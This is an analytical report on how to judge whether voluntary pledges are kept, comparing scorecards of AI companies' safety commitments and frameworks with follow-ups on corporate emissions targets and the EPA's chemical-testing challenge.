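Every indicator counts equally, so a commitment counts for more if the researchers split it into more indicators. Public reporting has seven indicators and red-teaming has three, so a company earns more than twice as many points for publishing a thorough report as for doing all the red-teaming. Reporting has more indicators because the White House text lists more items under it, not because anyone decided it matters more.

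Wang and colleagues also give scores that weight the eight commitments equally, instead of each indicator. The average then falls from 53 to 49 percent. Microsoft rises from 73 to 74 percent and overtakes Google, which falls from 77 to 72. OpenAI ranks first, Anthropic second and Apple last under both methods.

Another test of a rubric is whether two people who use it get the same answer. The two scorers agreed at first on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 percent, which the paper calls substantial. But two people who score at random will also agree quite often if there are only two possible scores. Statisticians correct for this with a figure called kappa, which is 0 if scorers agree no more than chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. The paper does not give each scorer's pass rate, but if each passed about 53 percent of the indicators, like the final scores, then:

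chance agreement = 0.533² + 0.467² ≈ 0.50

kappa = (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51

The scorers achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is moderate by a common rule of thumb. The result doesn't depend much on the assumed pass rates. If one scorer had passed 45 percent and the other 60, kappa would be about 0.52.

The scorers initially disagreed on 117 scores, an average of about seven per company, and seven indicators are worth 23 percentage points. The 70-point gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large for such disputes to explain. But OpenAI leads Anthropic by only one indicator, and a different pair of scorers could easily have reversed that. The final scores are probably better than the first ones, because four people discussed every dispute. Their agreement doesn't show that the scores are repeatable, though. To test that, a second team would have to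 apply the same rubric from scratch.

Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments. In the seventh, for example, companies promise to advance privacy and protect children but don't specify how much would be enough. The researchers recommend that future pledges state what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that companies report on each promise within a set time, such as six months. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists what the company has done about each of its commitments.

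### Scoring the promises instead of the conduct

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used a rubric to score the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, wanted to know what each framework commits its company to do and how that compares with practice in dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

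Their rubric has 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company finds risks, how it decides which are acceptable, how it reduces them, and who inside the company is responsible. Each criterion gets one of seven scores from 0 to 100 percent. For example, a criterion that the framework barely acknowledges gets 10 percent, and one that it addresses moderately well gets 50. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than loose wording such as "we may consider".

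Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent, and the median was 18. Stelling and colleagues also combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion into a hypothetical framework, which would score 54 percent. A company with the median score could therefore triple it using only promises that other companies have already made. The gap between the hypothetical framework and the median company was widest on internal responsibility, where the framework would score 75 percent and the median company scored 20.

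The frameworks share two weaknesses on testing. None describes a process for discovering new kinds of danger, and all twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on this. Open-ended red-teaming could do this, but the frameworks mostly stick to a few known categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. All twelve companies also scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often use words like "severe" that nobody can measure. Even if a company with such thresholds published every test result, an outsider could not tell whether its model had exceeded them.

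Anthropic's score of 34 percent rates its published framework against a deliberately demanding benchmark, so it does not show that the company kept a third of its promises or that it kept the Seoul pledge badly. Stelling and colleagues, who chose the benchmark, say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A company that promised very little could come last even if it kept every promise. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company could also come first by promising a great deal and then ignore its own framework, and they mention that xAI released a model without the report its framework had led readers to expect. They add that public scoring may tempt companies to make strong promises for the sake of reputation, which is how symbolic adoption starts.

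California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to a million dollars each time a company violates its own. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer wording such as "may consider" because it commits the company to less, which is also why the rubric marks it down.

Stelling and colleagues list two further limitations. They record whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could earn a high score for having a threshold, even one set so high that no dangerous model would reach it. The scoring also takes judgement, because "partially addressed" and "moderately addressed" are hard to tell apart, yet the first scores 25 percent and the second 50. One researcher scored three of the four groups first, another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed the results. This helps with consistency, but agreement from reviewers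 who have seen the first score is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who score separately. Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can dispute any of them. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

### When the promise changes

A company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first. Readers can detect this by comparing successive versions of a framework, but not from scores for a single version. This comparison is also one of the few checks on AI companies that requires no trust in them, because anyone with both versions can see which words the company removed.

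Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had made commitments vaguer or weaker without a clear justification. A company may have a good reason for a change, such as dropping a test because a better one exists or moving a threshold because it understands the danger better. Without a log that explains each change, outsiders can't easily tell such improvements from a weakening. One of their examples that looks like a weakening is xAI's framework, which contained specific capability thresholds in its draft form. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, and in August xAI published the final framework without the thresholds. The timing doesn't prove why xAI removed them, but the final framework could no longer be used to show that the model exceeded a limit.

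For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. The retreat became national news in the United States in July 2026, when WBUR's public radio report *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) said that the leading companies had backed away from some of their safety protocols.

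The four companies did not all weaken their commitments in the same way. Anthropic released the third version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute reported that it replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. The index says only that Meta had also weakened its commitments.

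The argument for such a condition is that a company that pauses alone may achieve little if less careful rivals carry on and take the lead. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The institute notes that all these statements depend on several companies in several countries, including China, stopping together on terms that each can verify, and that no company offered to go first. The argument against is that if every company's promise depends on what the others do, one careless company can release all the others from their promises. The panel thought this would encourage a race to the bottom, and it wants companies to commit to the pause whatever their competitors do.

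At Seoul, the companies promised to hold back a model that is too dangerous. That promise is closer to the panel's position because it has no exception for competition. But each company can revise its own thresholds at any time, so the conflict between the two texts may never be tested.

The panel may have been less unanimous than the headline findings suggest. In the index's detailed findings, one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The index's summary attributes that phrase to "reviewers", and its conclusion and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) attribute the view to the panel. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, went further in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute, saying that companies now planned to release systems even if doing so was demonstrably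 unsafe. That is his interpretation of the new conditions. Companies have given themselves more freedom by changing the text, but showing how they use it requires evidence about actual releases.

An overall grade can hide a change like Anthropic's withdrawal of its strongest promise. The company's grade stayed at C+ between the winter 2025 edition and the summer 2026 one, and its framework still got the best mark of the nine, a B−. The reviewers credited it with detailed thresholds, outside checks on whether the company follows its own procedures, and external reviews of its risk reports. Scores also go out of date. Stelling and colleagues' 34 percent for Anthropic applies to version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which the company has since replaced.

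The fairest approach is to judge each model by the version of the company's commitments in force at its release, and to report separately what the earlier version would have required. Otherwise, a company that weakens its commitments will appear to be getting better at keeping them.

### Why the rankings differ

Six of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index concern testing. They cover tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard the testers tried to draw those capabilities out, trials that measure how much a model helps people do harm, independent review of the company's evaluations, outside testing before release, and bug bounties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for this group. Meta got a D+, xAI got a D−, and the other four companies failed.

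The written findings are more useful than the grades. No company had run a trial of how much its flagship model helps people do harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its evaluations. OpenAI was the only company to disclose the timing of outside testing relative to its own use of a model, and it said the testing finished after a period of broad use inside the company. A test before public release can therefore come too late to prevent harm from internal use.

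| Company | White House commitments, Wang and colleagues | Passes on the five testing indicators, Wang and colleagues | Safety framework, Stelling and colleagues | Testing grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 5 | 33% | C+ | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 5 | 34% | C+ | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 3 | 20% | C+ | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 2 | 18% | not graded | not graded |
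| Meta | 67% | 3 | 21% | D+ | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 2 | 18% | not graded | not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 3 | 16% | not graded | not graded |
| xAI | did not sign | did not sign | 16% | D− | F |

OpenAI and Anthropic lead in all three studies, so their position is unlikely to depend on one team's choices. However, all three studies rely heavily on what companies publish and would share any bias towards companies that publish a lot. The order below the top two varies. Meta scores slightly above Google for its framework but well below it in the index. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, shows an even wider gap, with 20 percent for Google DeepMind and 5 for Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework makes firmer commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, while Google's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".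 The other two scorecards also count things like safety research and model reports, so Meta can score lower on them despite having the better framework.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also had more freedom than the other scorers. They gave one grade for each group of indicators and decided which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how closely the reviewers agreed, as they can for Wang and colleagues. Axios noted that several of the panellists share the institute's serious worries about advanced AI. Those worries might make all the grades harsher, but would not by themselves explain why one company ranks above another.

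The institute sent every company a questionnaire and uses whether the company completed it as one of its indicators, so not responding probably affects the ranking. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, and they have the four lowest overall scores. They may have less to report, or they may do more than they disclose. The institute concedes that it can't readily separate poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume the companies' official reports are truthful. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers like itself, which release their model weights and leave customers to add the safety controls they need. That might excuse some missing safeguards, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has published no safety framework after signing the Seoul commitments.

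The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose. It inspired the rubric of Wang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the index. Its 100 indicators cover the data and computing power behind a model, the model's capabilities and risks, and how people use it. Testing for dangerous capabilities is a small part of what they cover. A developer could rank high by describing its training data in detail and still have tested very little, so a high rank is weak evidence that the company kept a promise to test.

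## Emissions targets followed to their deadline

When a promise has a number and a date, researchers can wait for the date and count how many companies reached the number, how many missed it, and how many no longer mention it. Before then, a company can answer a poor score by saying that it hasn't finished yet.

Enough corporate emissions targets came due in 2020 to allow a large count for the first time. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies from around the world with targets for that year. Together they directly emitted 2.5 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2020, about 5 percent of the global total.

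### How the researchers sorted the targets

The data came from CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which sends companies a questionnaire about their emissions every year. Companies report whether they had an active target and, if so, when it ends, how much of their emissions it covers and what percentage of the target they have completed. Because they answer year after year, researchers can find a target in a company's 2016 answers and look for it again in its 2021 answers.

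Jiang and colleagues included only substantial targets, which had to run for more than three years and cover more than 80 percent of either the emissions from the company's own operations or those from producing the energy it buys. The average target was a cut of about 24 percent. They excluded companies that had stopped answering CDP altogether, because they thought outside business events were probably the reason. This may make the results look a little better than they were, since a company that expects to miss its target can also stop answering.

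They then sorted the companies by what each had last told CDP about its target:

- 633 achieved it, meaning that they reported 100 percent progress or marked the target as achieved, in 2020 or earlier.
- 88 failed, meaning that they still listed the target in the 2021 questionnaire, which covered 2020, and had not reached it.
- 320 "disappeared". They had last mentioned the target before 2021, when it was still unfinished, but went on answering CDP's other questions.

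Some companies had several targets. A company counted as a failure if any of its targets failed, and as disappeared only if none was achieved or failed. A company that met one target and silently dropped another therefore counted as a success, so more than 320 companies may have dropped a target.

### Three success rates

The share of companies that kept their promise depends on what one assumes about the 320.

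| Assumption about the 320 disappeared companies | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 633 / 721 | 88% |
| Count them all as misses | 633 / 1,041 | 61% |
| Assume that 63.2% of them missed | (633 + 118) / 1,041 | 72% |

The 88 percent is probably too high for the whole group, because the companies that stopped reporting on their targets seem to have done much worse than the others. Many of them kept reporting their emissions, so Jiang and colleagues could compare some companies' 2020 emissions with the level they had promised. Of these companies, 63.2 percent would have missed their targets, compared with 12 percent of those that reported an outcome.

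The 72 percent is an extrapolation to all 320 companies. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*, the rate comes from the 117 that had absolute targets, which limit total tonnes of emissions. The researchers couldn't calculate a rate for intensity targets, because companies measure them against different units, such as output or sales, and the 2020 figures for those units weren't available. Intensity targets are easier for a growing company to meet, so the other 203 companies may have done better than the 117.

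The range can be narrowed without extrapolating. If 63.2 percent of the 117 companies missed their targets, then 74 missed and 43 met them. Adding those 43 to the 633 successes, and assuming nothing about the remaining 203, puts the success rate between 65 and 84 percent.

Leaving out silent companies can also distort comparisons between industries. Of the 28 energy companies in the sample, 15 achieved their targets, 2 failed and 11 reported no outcome. Among the 17 with known outcomes, the success rate is 88 percent, the same as for the whole sample when calculated this way. Among all 28, it is 54 percent, the second lowest of eleven industries. Anyone who scores a pledge must decide whether to count silent companies, such as the AI companies that signed the Seoul commitments and then published no framework.

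### Why silence is not proof of failure

Some companies had replaced their 2020 target with a more ambitious one. Columbia News Service gives the example of Finnair, Finland's national airline, which said in 2017 that it would cut the intensity of its carbon emissions by about 17 percent from 2013 levels by 2020. By 2020 its financial statements no longer mentioned this target, and it had instead promised to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. The new targets are much bigger, but they have later deadlines and don't show whether Finnair met the old one.

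The evidence on the disappeared companies as a group is mixed. Jiang and colleagues compared emissions cuts from real changes, such as better energy efficiency or a switch to renewable power, and found no significant difference between these companies and the ones that achieved their targets. But the disappeared companies were more likely to have been behind schedule in earlier years. A company could fit both findings if it became more efficient while it grew. The pandemic doesn't explain most of the disappearances, since only 15 percent of them happened in 2020.

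In countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, targets disappeared at 34 percent of the companies, compared with 22 percent elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may lose less by dropping a target than by missing it. Another explanation they offer is that companies in countries without such rules may be reporting successes of lower quality. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, and countries with disclosure rules differ from the others in many other ways.

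Outsiders can't investigate individual cases, because the researchers' agreement with CDP forbids them to name the companies whose targets disappeared.

### Who noticed the failures

Few of the 88 companies that failed drew attention to it. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of them. Of these, 26 acknowledged the miss, and only 16 did so in plain words such as "failed" or "missed". The others left readers to compare the target with the result, or didn't mention it. All twelve companies that issued press releases about the outcome of their targets had met them.

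The researchers also searched two business news databases and found coverage of 3 of the 88 failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan. They searched for keywords in headlines, so they would have missed articles that mentioned a failed target only in the body. Even so, they found coverage of 48 of the successful companies with the same search.

All three had plainly admitted the failure in their own reports. The other 72 companies either had not done so or had reports the researchers couldn't find, and none received any coverage. The three may also have drawn coverage because they are large companies, which journalists watch more closely. Around the time of the articles, shares of Kraft Heinz fell by 5.8 percent and those of FedEx by 4.2 percent, after adjusting for normal returns, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two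 cases are weak evidence that the coverage had these effects, especially since the share price figures cover more than a week, when other news could have moved prices. If reporters learn of failures only from companies that admit them, a company that misses its target is safer keeping quiet, which worries Jiang and colleagues.

Across the whole sample, share prices and trading volumes showed no significant reaction when the outcomes became public. Changes in environmental shareholder proposals, the tone of news coverage and rating agencies' environmental scores did not differ significantly between companies that missed their targets and companies that met them. One agency, MSCI, did give lower scores to companies that had missed easy targets.

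These tests could have missed a modest penalty. The data on shareholder proposals cover only American companies, and only 16 of those had failed. The data also end in 2021, and CDP didn't give investors the results until October of that year, so a slower response had little time to show up.

Announcing a target did bring rewards. Share prices didn't react significantly, but news coverage became more favourable over the longer term, and both rating agencies in the study raised companies' environmental scores. A company could therefore improve its reputation by making a promise and, as far as anyone could detect, keep the benefit after breaking it. Companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental performance. Jiang and colleagues think this fits the idea that firms had noticed the lack of consequences, but a simpler explanation may be that the companies with the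 best records set targets first.

### Achieved, but because of the target?

The companies themselves reported both the emissions and the progress figures in the study. The researchers checked the outcomes against reported emissions cuts and found that companies that missed their targets had cut less, but those figures came from the same questionnaire. Nobody checked them against an independent record, although Kim and Lyon had done so for the electric utilities in the greenhouse gas registry.

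The study also does not estimate what the companies would have done without a target. Every company in it had one, and these companies were more valuable and already had better environmental performance than others that responded to CDP. The pandemic may also have helped some companies meet their targets, because it cut travel and production in the year the targets fell due.

Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* that adding companies without targets to the study wouldn't be enough to reveal the targets' effect. Suppose a company would normally emit 100 tonnes, and a carbon tax makes it worthwhile to cut that to 80. If the company announces a target of 80 and meets it, it has kept its commitment, but the target didn't reduce its emissions. Now suppose an identical company in a country without the tax cuts its emissions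 to 80 tonnes purely because of its own target. An untargeted company that pays the tax would also emit 80 tonnes, so a researcher who compared the two would wrongly conclude that the target had no effect. A company's emissions can also fall because it sold a factory or because its local grid became cleaner.

### Targets that change before they fall due

Aldy and colleagues also built a database of the targets that 2,986 American listed companies announced between 2000 and 2024. Research assistants collected the targets from the companies' own reports, and the team then emailed every company so that it could correct its entry. Of the companies with at least one reduction target, 83 percent revised a target before its deadline. About 15 percent of the revisions made the target level more ambitious, 42 percent made it less ambitious and 44 percent left it the same.

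A single revision can make a target tougher in one way and easier in another. The electric utility Xcel Energy promised to cut its emissions intensity by 7 percent by 2012 but missed that target. In 2015 it promised to cut its total emissions to 23 percent below their 2005 level by 2017, and missed that target too. In 2018 it promised a cut of 80 percent by 2030. Aldy and colleagues used emissions data for individual generating units, rather than Xcel's own account of its progress, to establish that it had missed the first two targets.

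The database also shows that CDP's coverage of American companies has become less complete. Of the American companies with targets in 2023, 58 percent appeared only in the new database. The gap was much smaller in the early 2010s, so it matters less for the targets that ended in 2020. But anyone who repeats the study for targets ending in 2030 using CDP alone could miss more than half of the American companies. A legal requirement to disclose targets would help, and Jiang and colleagues argued for one that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had proposed. The commission adopted a climate disclosure rule in 2024, suspended it when opponents sued, and signalled in May 2026 that it would rescind it.

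The number of companies with a target is a poor guide to how those targets change. In the new database, it fell from 1,135 in 2023 to 1,056 in 2024, as Salvador (2026) notes in *Corporate climate targets often change before their deadlines*. The research group Net Zero Tracker follows large companies and governments worldwide, and its *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) found that 47 percent of them had a net zero or similar target, the same share as a year earlier. Yet among the 50 largest listed companies, the group found that more had weakened or dropped targets than had strengthened them, mostly since 2024.

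Such changes are easy to miss, as they are in rewritten AI safety frameworks. *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (Tatlow, 2026) gives several examples from the group's records. The bank UBS moved a target from 2025 to 2035 and disclosed this on page 44 of a sustainability report, where it described the old target as "replaced". HSBC announced on a web page that it had "revisited" its plan to reach net zero in its own operations, travel and supply chain by 2030. Its new target was a 40 percent cut by that date. Shell put its weaker targets in small print on page 49, but printed the old ones for comparison. Tatlow recommends that companies keep every earlier target publicly available and announce changes as prominently as they announced the original targets.

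## A chemical-testing pledge tracked substance by substance

Outsiders who have a list of a company's products can check a promise to test them product by product, whereas an emissions target sets a single number to reach. The closest precedent for the AI companies' promise is the High Production Volume Challenge, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the chemical industry's main trade association and an environmental group launched in October 1998. It asked companies for basic safety data on every chemical made in or imported into the United States in amounts of at least a million pounds (about 450 tonnes) a year, a list of 2,782 chemicals.

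The environmental group was the Environmental Defense Fund, known for part of this period as Environmental Defense. In 1997 it had reported that most high-volume chemicals lacked public toxicity data. EPA then checked nearly all of these chemicals. According to its 2004 progress report, *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program*, 43 percent had no public data on basic toxicity and only 7 percent had a full set of basic data.

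### What sponsors promised

A company volunteered by "sponsoring" a chemical, alone or with other firms that made it. It then had to do three things:

1. Summarise the existing studies and submit them with a test plan, which explained how it would fill any gaps.
2. Wait 120 days while EPA and the public commented.
3. Run any tests that were still needed and submit a final data set.

The data set had about 20 items, such as whether the chemical poisons fish, damages genes or harms reproduction. These items are enough to decide which chemicals need a closer look, but not to declare one safe. Final data sets were due by the end of 2004, and EPA was to make everything public by the end of 2005.

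Companies could instead work through a parallel international programme, in which governments reviewed the results. That route required no test plan and gave the public no chance to comment.

EPA needed volunteers because it could rarely force companies to test chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, it had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment were substantially exposed. It also had to show that existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary. Denison (2007), in *High Hopes, Low Marks*, called this a Catch-22, because the agency needed evidence about a chemical before it could demand evidence. In 2006 GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress, reported that EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals that were already on the market when it began its reviews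 in 1979.

EPA nevertheless said it would require testing of any chemical nobody sponsored. It proposed a first rule for 37 such chemicals in December 2000 and took more than five years to finish it. The final rule covered 17 chemicals, and EPA later dropped one more. Of the 20 removed before the rule was final, companies had sponsored 13 and no longer made the other seven in large enough amounts. In 2006 EPA ordered manufacturers to hand over existing studies on 243 unsponsored chemicals, and companies soon sponsored 28 of them. The threat of regulation, though slow and weak, seems to have led some companies to volunteer.

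### The count of July 2007

Richard Denison, a scientist at Environmental Defense, recorded how far each chemical had progressed by July 2007. EPA had removed 425 chemicals from the original list. Companies no longer made 327 of these in large amounts, 53 had been listed by mistake, and testing the other 45, mostly natural products such as sugars, would have added nothing. Foreign and US government bodies were handling another 193. Of the 2,164 chemicals left for companies to sponsor, they had sponsored 1,899, leaving 265 "orphans" without sponsors.

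| What the percentage measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Listed chemicals with a sponsor | 1,899 / 2,782 | 68% |
| Chemicals still in scope with a sponsor | 1,899 / 2,164 | 88% |
| Sponsored chemicals with an initial submission | 1,515 / 1,899 | 80% |
| Sponsored chemicals with a final submission | 959 / 1,899 | 51% |
| Chemicals with an initial submission that also had a final one | 959 / 1,515 | 63% |
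| Chemicals still in scope with a final submission | 959 / 2,164 | 44% |
| Listed chemicals with a final submission from a company | 959 / 2,782 | 34% |

As a measure of how many companies volunteered, 88 percent is fairer than 68 percent, because it leaves out chemicals that didn't need a sponsor, such as sugar. Two and a half years after the deadline, sponsors had finished 51 percent of the 1,899 chemicals they signed up for, and this is the figure that measures whether they kept their word. The 63 percent figure leaves out sponsors that had not started, much as the highest success rate for emissions targets left out companies whose targets had disappeared. For someone who wants to know about the chemicals in a local factory, the 44 percent figure matters most, because it also counts orphans, the chemicals with no sponsor, and these tell that person as little as chemicals whose sponsors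 are late. Denison gave the industry a B+ for sponsorship and an F for final submissions.

The 51 percent figure may overstate how many chemicals had complete data. For 704 of the 959 chemicals, "final" meant that the sponsor considered its data complete, and in some cases EPA had not yet received the final submission. Governments had approved reports on the other 255, or 13 percent of all sponsored chemicals. EPA had only begun its own checks. It had drafted five assessments based on final submissions, and at least two of them identified missing data. Five is too few to estimate how many other final submissions had gaps.

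The international route was slower, especially at the start. Only 52 percent of its chemicals had an initial submission, compared with 97 percent of those sponsored directly. For final submissions, the figures were 45 and 54 percent. Denison and Florini (2003) had warned in an earlier progress report, *Facing the Challenge*, that more than 230 sponsors had switched to the international route in a single year, and that this put the deadline and public scrutiny at risk. Some of the delay was outside the companies' control, because a government usually had to review each report before it could go forward.

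### How sponsors filled the gaps

Sponsors planned to fill 50 to 60 percent of the data points with results from existing experiments, many of them unpublished, and to estimate another 30 to 40 percent from computer models or from similar chemicals. They proposed new tests for fewer than 10 percent.

A company that makes five chemicals differing only in the length of a carbon chain can test those with the shortest and longest chains and estimate the toxicity of the three in between. This saves money and laboratory animals, and it works well if the five behave alike. The programme encouraged such grouping, and about 80 percent of the sponsored chemicals ended up in groups. But a sponsor has a financial reason to see similarities that aren't there. Denison also worried that companies could accept an estimate when it cleared their chemical and run a test only when it didn't.

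EPA and the advocacy group Environmental Defense reviewed the initial submissions. At least one of them thought more testing was or might be needed for 336 of 404 submissions, or 83 percent. That figure includes both firm objections and cases where the submission had too little information to judge. Of the 344 submissions that both organisations reviewed, both raised such a concern about 163, or 47 percent, so the doubts did not come from the advocacy group alone. At least one reviewer also rejected the sponsor's case for grouping chemicals in nearly half of the proposals that relied on it.

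These plans were first drafts. Many sponsors revised them after the comments, but Denison had no systematic way to tell how many had fixed the problems.

Environmental Defense also had two toxicologists grade each submission it reviewed, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points. The average fell from 3.4 in 2001 to 1.8 in 2006. The averages are consistent with several explanations. The most committed companies may have submitted first, just as the early adopters of executive incentive plans were more serious than later ones. Sponsors may have left the most difficult chemicals until last, or the graders may have become stricter.

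### What the industry and the agency counted

According to Denison, the American Chemistry Council, the trade association that helped launch the programme, repeatedly claimed that the programme was finished and had provided complete data for more than 2,200 chemicals. That is close to the 2,272 chemicals that companies had sponsored, including 373 that were not on the original list. By Denison's count, sponsors had made final submissions for 1,195 of the 2,272, so the claim was about a thousand too high.

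The council also argued that the industry had never been ignorant about its chemicals and that the data had simply not been public. The evidence partly supports this. Of the roughly 11,600 existing studies that sponsors had summarised by 2004, 59 percent had not been public before the programme, and EPA inferred from this that many companies had already looked into the hazards. Much of what the programme achieved was therefore disclosure of testing done years earlier. Denison replied that unpublished studies filled only about a third of the data points, and that reviewers frequently questioned their quality.

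EPA's own reports were much more favourable than Denison's. In 2004 the agency praised the programme's "outstanding progress" and reported that sponsors had submitted test plans for 92 percent of the chemicals they had sponsored directly, while 24 percent of those on the international route had been assessed. A later EPA web page, *Basic Information*, called the voluntary effort a success because companies had sponsored over 2,200 chemicals and released more than 8,100 unpublished studies. It gave no number for completed data sets. Environmental Defense had also once measured progress by commitments. In *Companies Volunteer Early to Fill Key Data Gaps on Over 1,100 Chemicals*, its lawyer Karen Florini said the first round of commitments alone represented "nearly 20 years' worth of progress".

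The programme probably led companies to release data that they would otherwise have kept private or never produced. Some evidence comes from chemicals that were not on the list because they crossed the million-pound threshold after 1990. EPA examined 235 of them and found that 49 percent had no public hazard data and 2 percent had at least some data in all six main categories. The original chemicals had slightly better coverage in 1998, before the programme began. Companies evidently published little unless asked, though the comparison is rough because newer chemicals have had less time to accumulate studies.

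In 2005 the industry announced its own programme for 574 of the newer chemicals, without significant EPA involvement. Companies sponsored 40 percent of them, and none of the resulting data was public by July 2007.

### When a test is not worth running

Denison complained that companies tested too little. In *Animal Use and Lessons Learned in the U.S. High Production Volume Chemicals*, Bishop, Manuppello and colleagues (2012) read the same kind of test plans and objected that companies and EPA had called for too many tests. All four researchers worked for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, which campaigns against animal testing, but their examples are specific and hard to dismiss.

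The analysis covered 428 plans for 1,420 chemicals and looked only at the data points that might need an animal test. Data from similar chemicals filled 55 percent of these, existing results filled 27 percent, and new animal tests filled 6.6 percent. Sponsors initially proposed 334 animal tests. EPA told them that 49 were unnecessary and that tests using fewer or no animals could replace another 62. Sponsors still ran 12 of the 49 tests that EPA had called unnecessary.

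One industry group planned a series of tests on ethane, propane, butane and isobutane, although these gases explode at concentrations lower than those that affect health. After criticism, it dropped many of the tests but still ran one on each gas, and found little or no effect. The sponsor of butyllithium, which reacts violently with air and moisture, proposed no animal tests, and EPA agreed that they weren't feasible.

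Bishop and colleagues estimate that the programme used about 127,000 animals, compared with 3.5 million if companies had run every test separately on every chemical. The researchers assumed that sponsors who never replied to EPA's comments ran the tests the agency had recommended, so the true number may be lower.

A company can skip a pointless test and still keep a promise to find out whether its product is dangerous, so the low share of new tests doesn't prove that sponsors did too little. That share has to be read alongside reviewers' assessments of the reasons for not testing, which indicate that many plans were weak.

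### After 2007

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of final data sets since Denison's, so the programme's eventual completion rate is unknown. Work continued, though, and by January 2010 sponsors had revised 330 of the 413 test plans that EPA had commented on. The agency was still posting new material in May 2012, more than seven years after the original deadline.

EPA had also agreed to describe the hazards of about 1,200 of the chemicals, and identify any remaining gaps, by the end of 2009. That June, the Environmental Defense Fund (2009) wrote that the agency was far from meeting this goal. In a press release, *ChAMP Just Doesn't Have the REACH*, the group accused EPA of significantly overstating how many high-volume chemicals it had enough data to assess.

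The orphans took even longer. By October 2011 EPA had issued rules requiring tests of 51 of them and had proposed a fourth rule for another 23. A decade later, EPA (2021) reported that it was making more use of its power to order companies to test, including for effects on children.

### The children's programme

EPA had already tried to get companies to volunteer data on children's health. In December 2000 it announced the Voluntary Children's Chemical Evaluation Program, a pilot covering 23 chemicals that monitoring had found in people's bodies, food, water or air. By June 2001, 35 companies and 10 groups of companies had sponsored 20 of them. Sponsors first submitted what was known about a chemical's toxicity and children's exposure to it. Outside experts discussed the submission, and EPA then decided whether to ask for a second and perhaps a third tier of more demanding studies. Sponsors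 committed to one tier at a time, so they could leave before the expensive tests began.

In *EPA's Voluntary Chemical Evaluation Program Did Not Achieve Children's Health Protection Goals* (2011), the EPA's Office of Inspector General, an internal watchdog, traced where each chemical had stopped in the program.

| Where the chemical stopped | Number | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No company sponsored it | 3 | One was a pesticide, which the law did not cover; companies no longer made the other two |
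| The sponsor never submitted first-tier data | 5 | EPA had stopped paying for the expert reviews, and sponsors chose not to pay themselves |
| EPA wanted further studies and did not get them | 7 | Companies were taking three off the market; sponsors declined to continue with the other four |
| EPA never decided whether it needed more | 2 | None given |
| EPA had enough data | 6 | Not applicable |

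EPA asked for further studies on seven chemicals and received none. Three of the seven were flame retardants that their sponsors were withdrawing, which may protect children better than another study would. The other four were benzene, toluene and two forms of xylene. The inspector general's evaluation gives the number of companies that took part but not their names, so readers can't tell which ones declined.

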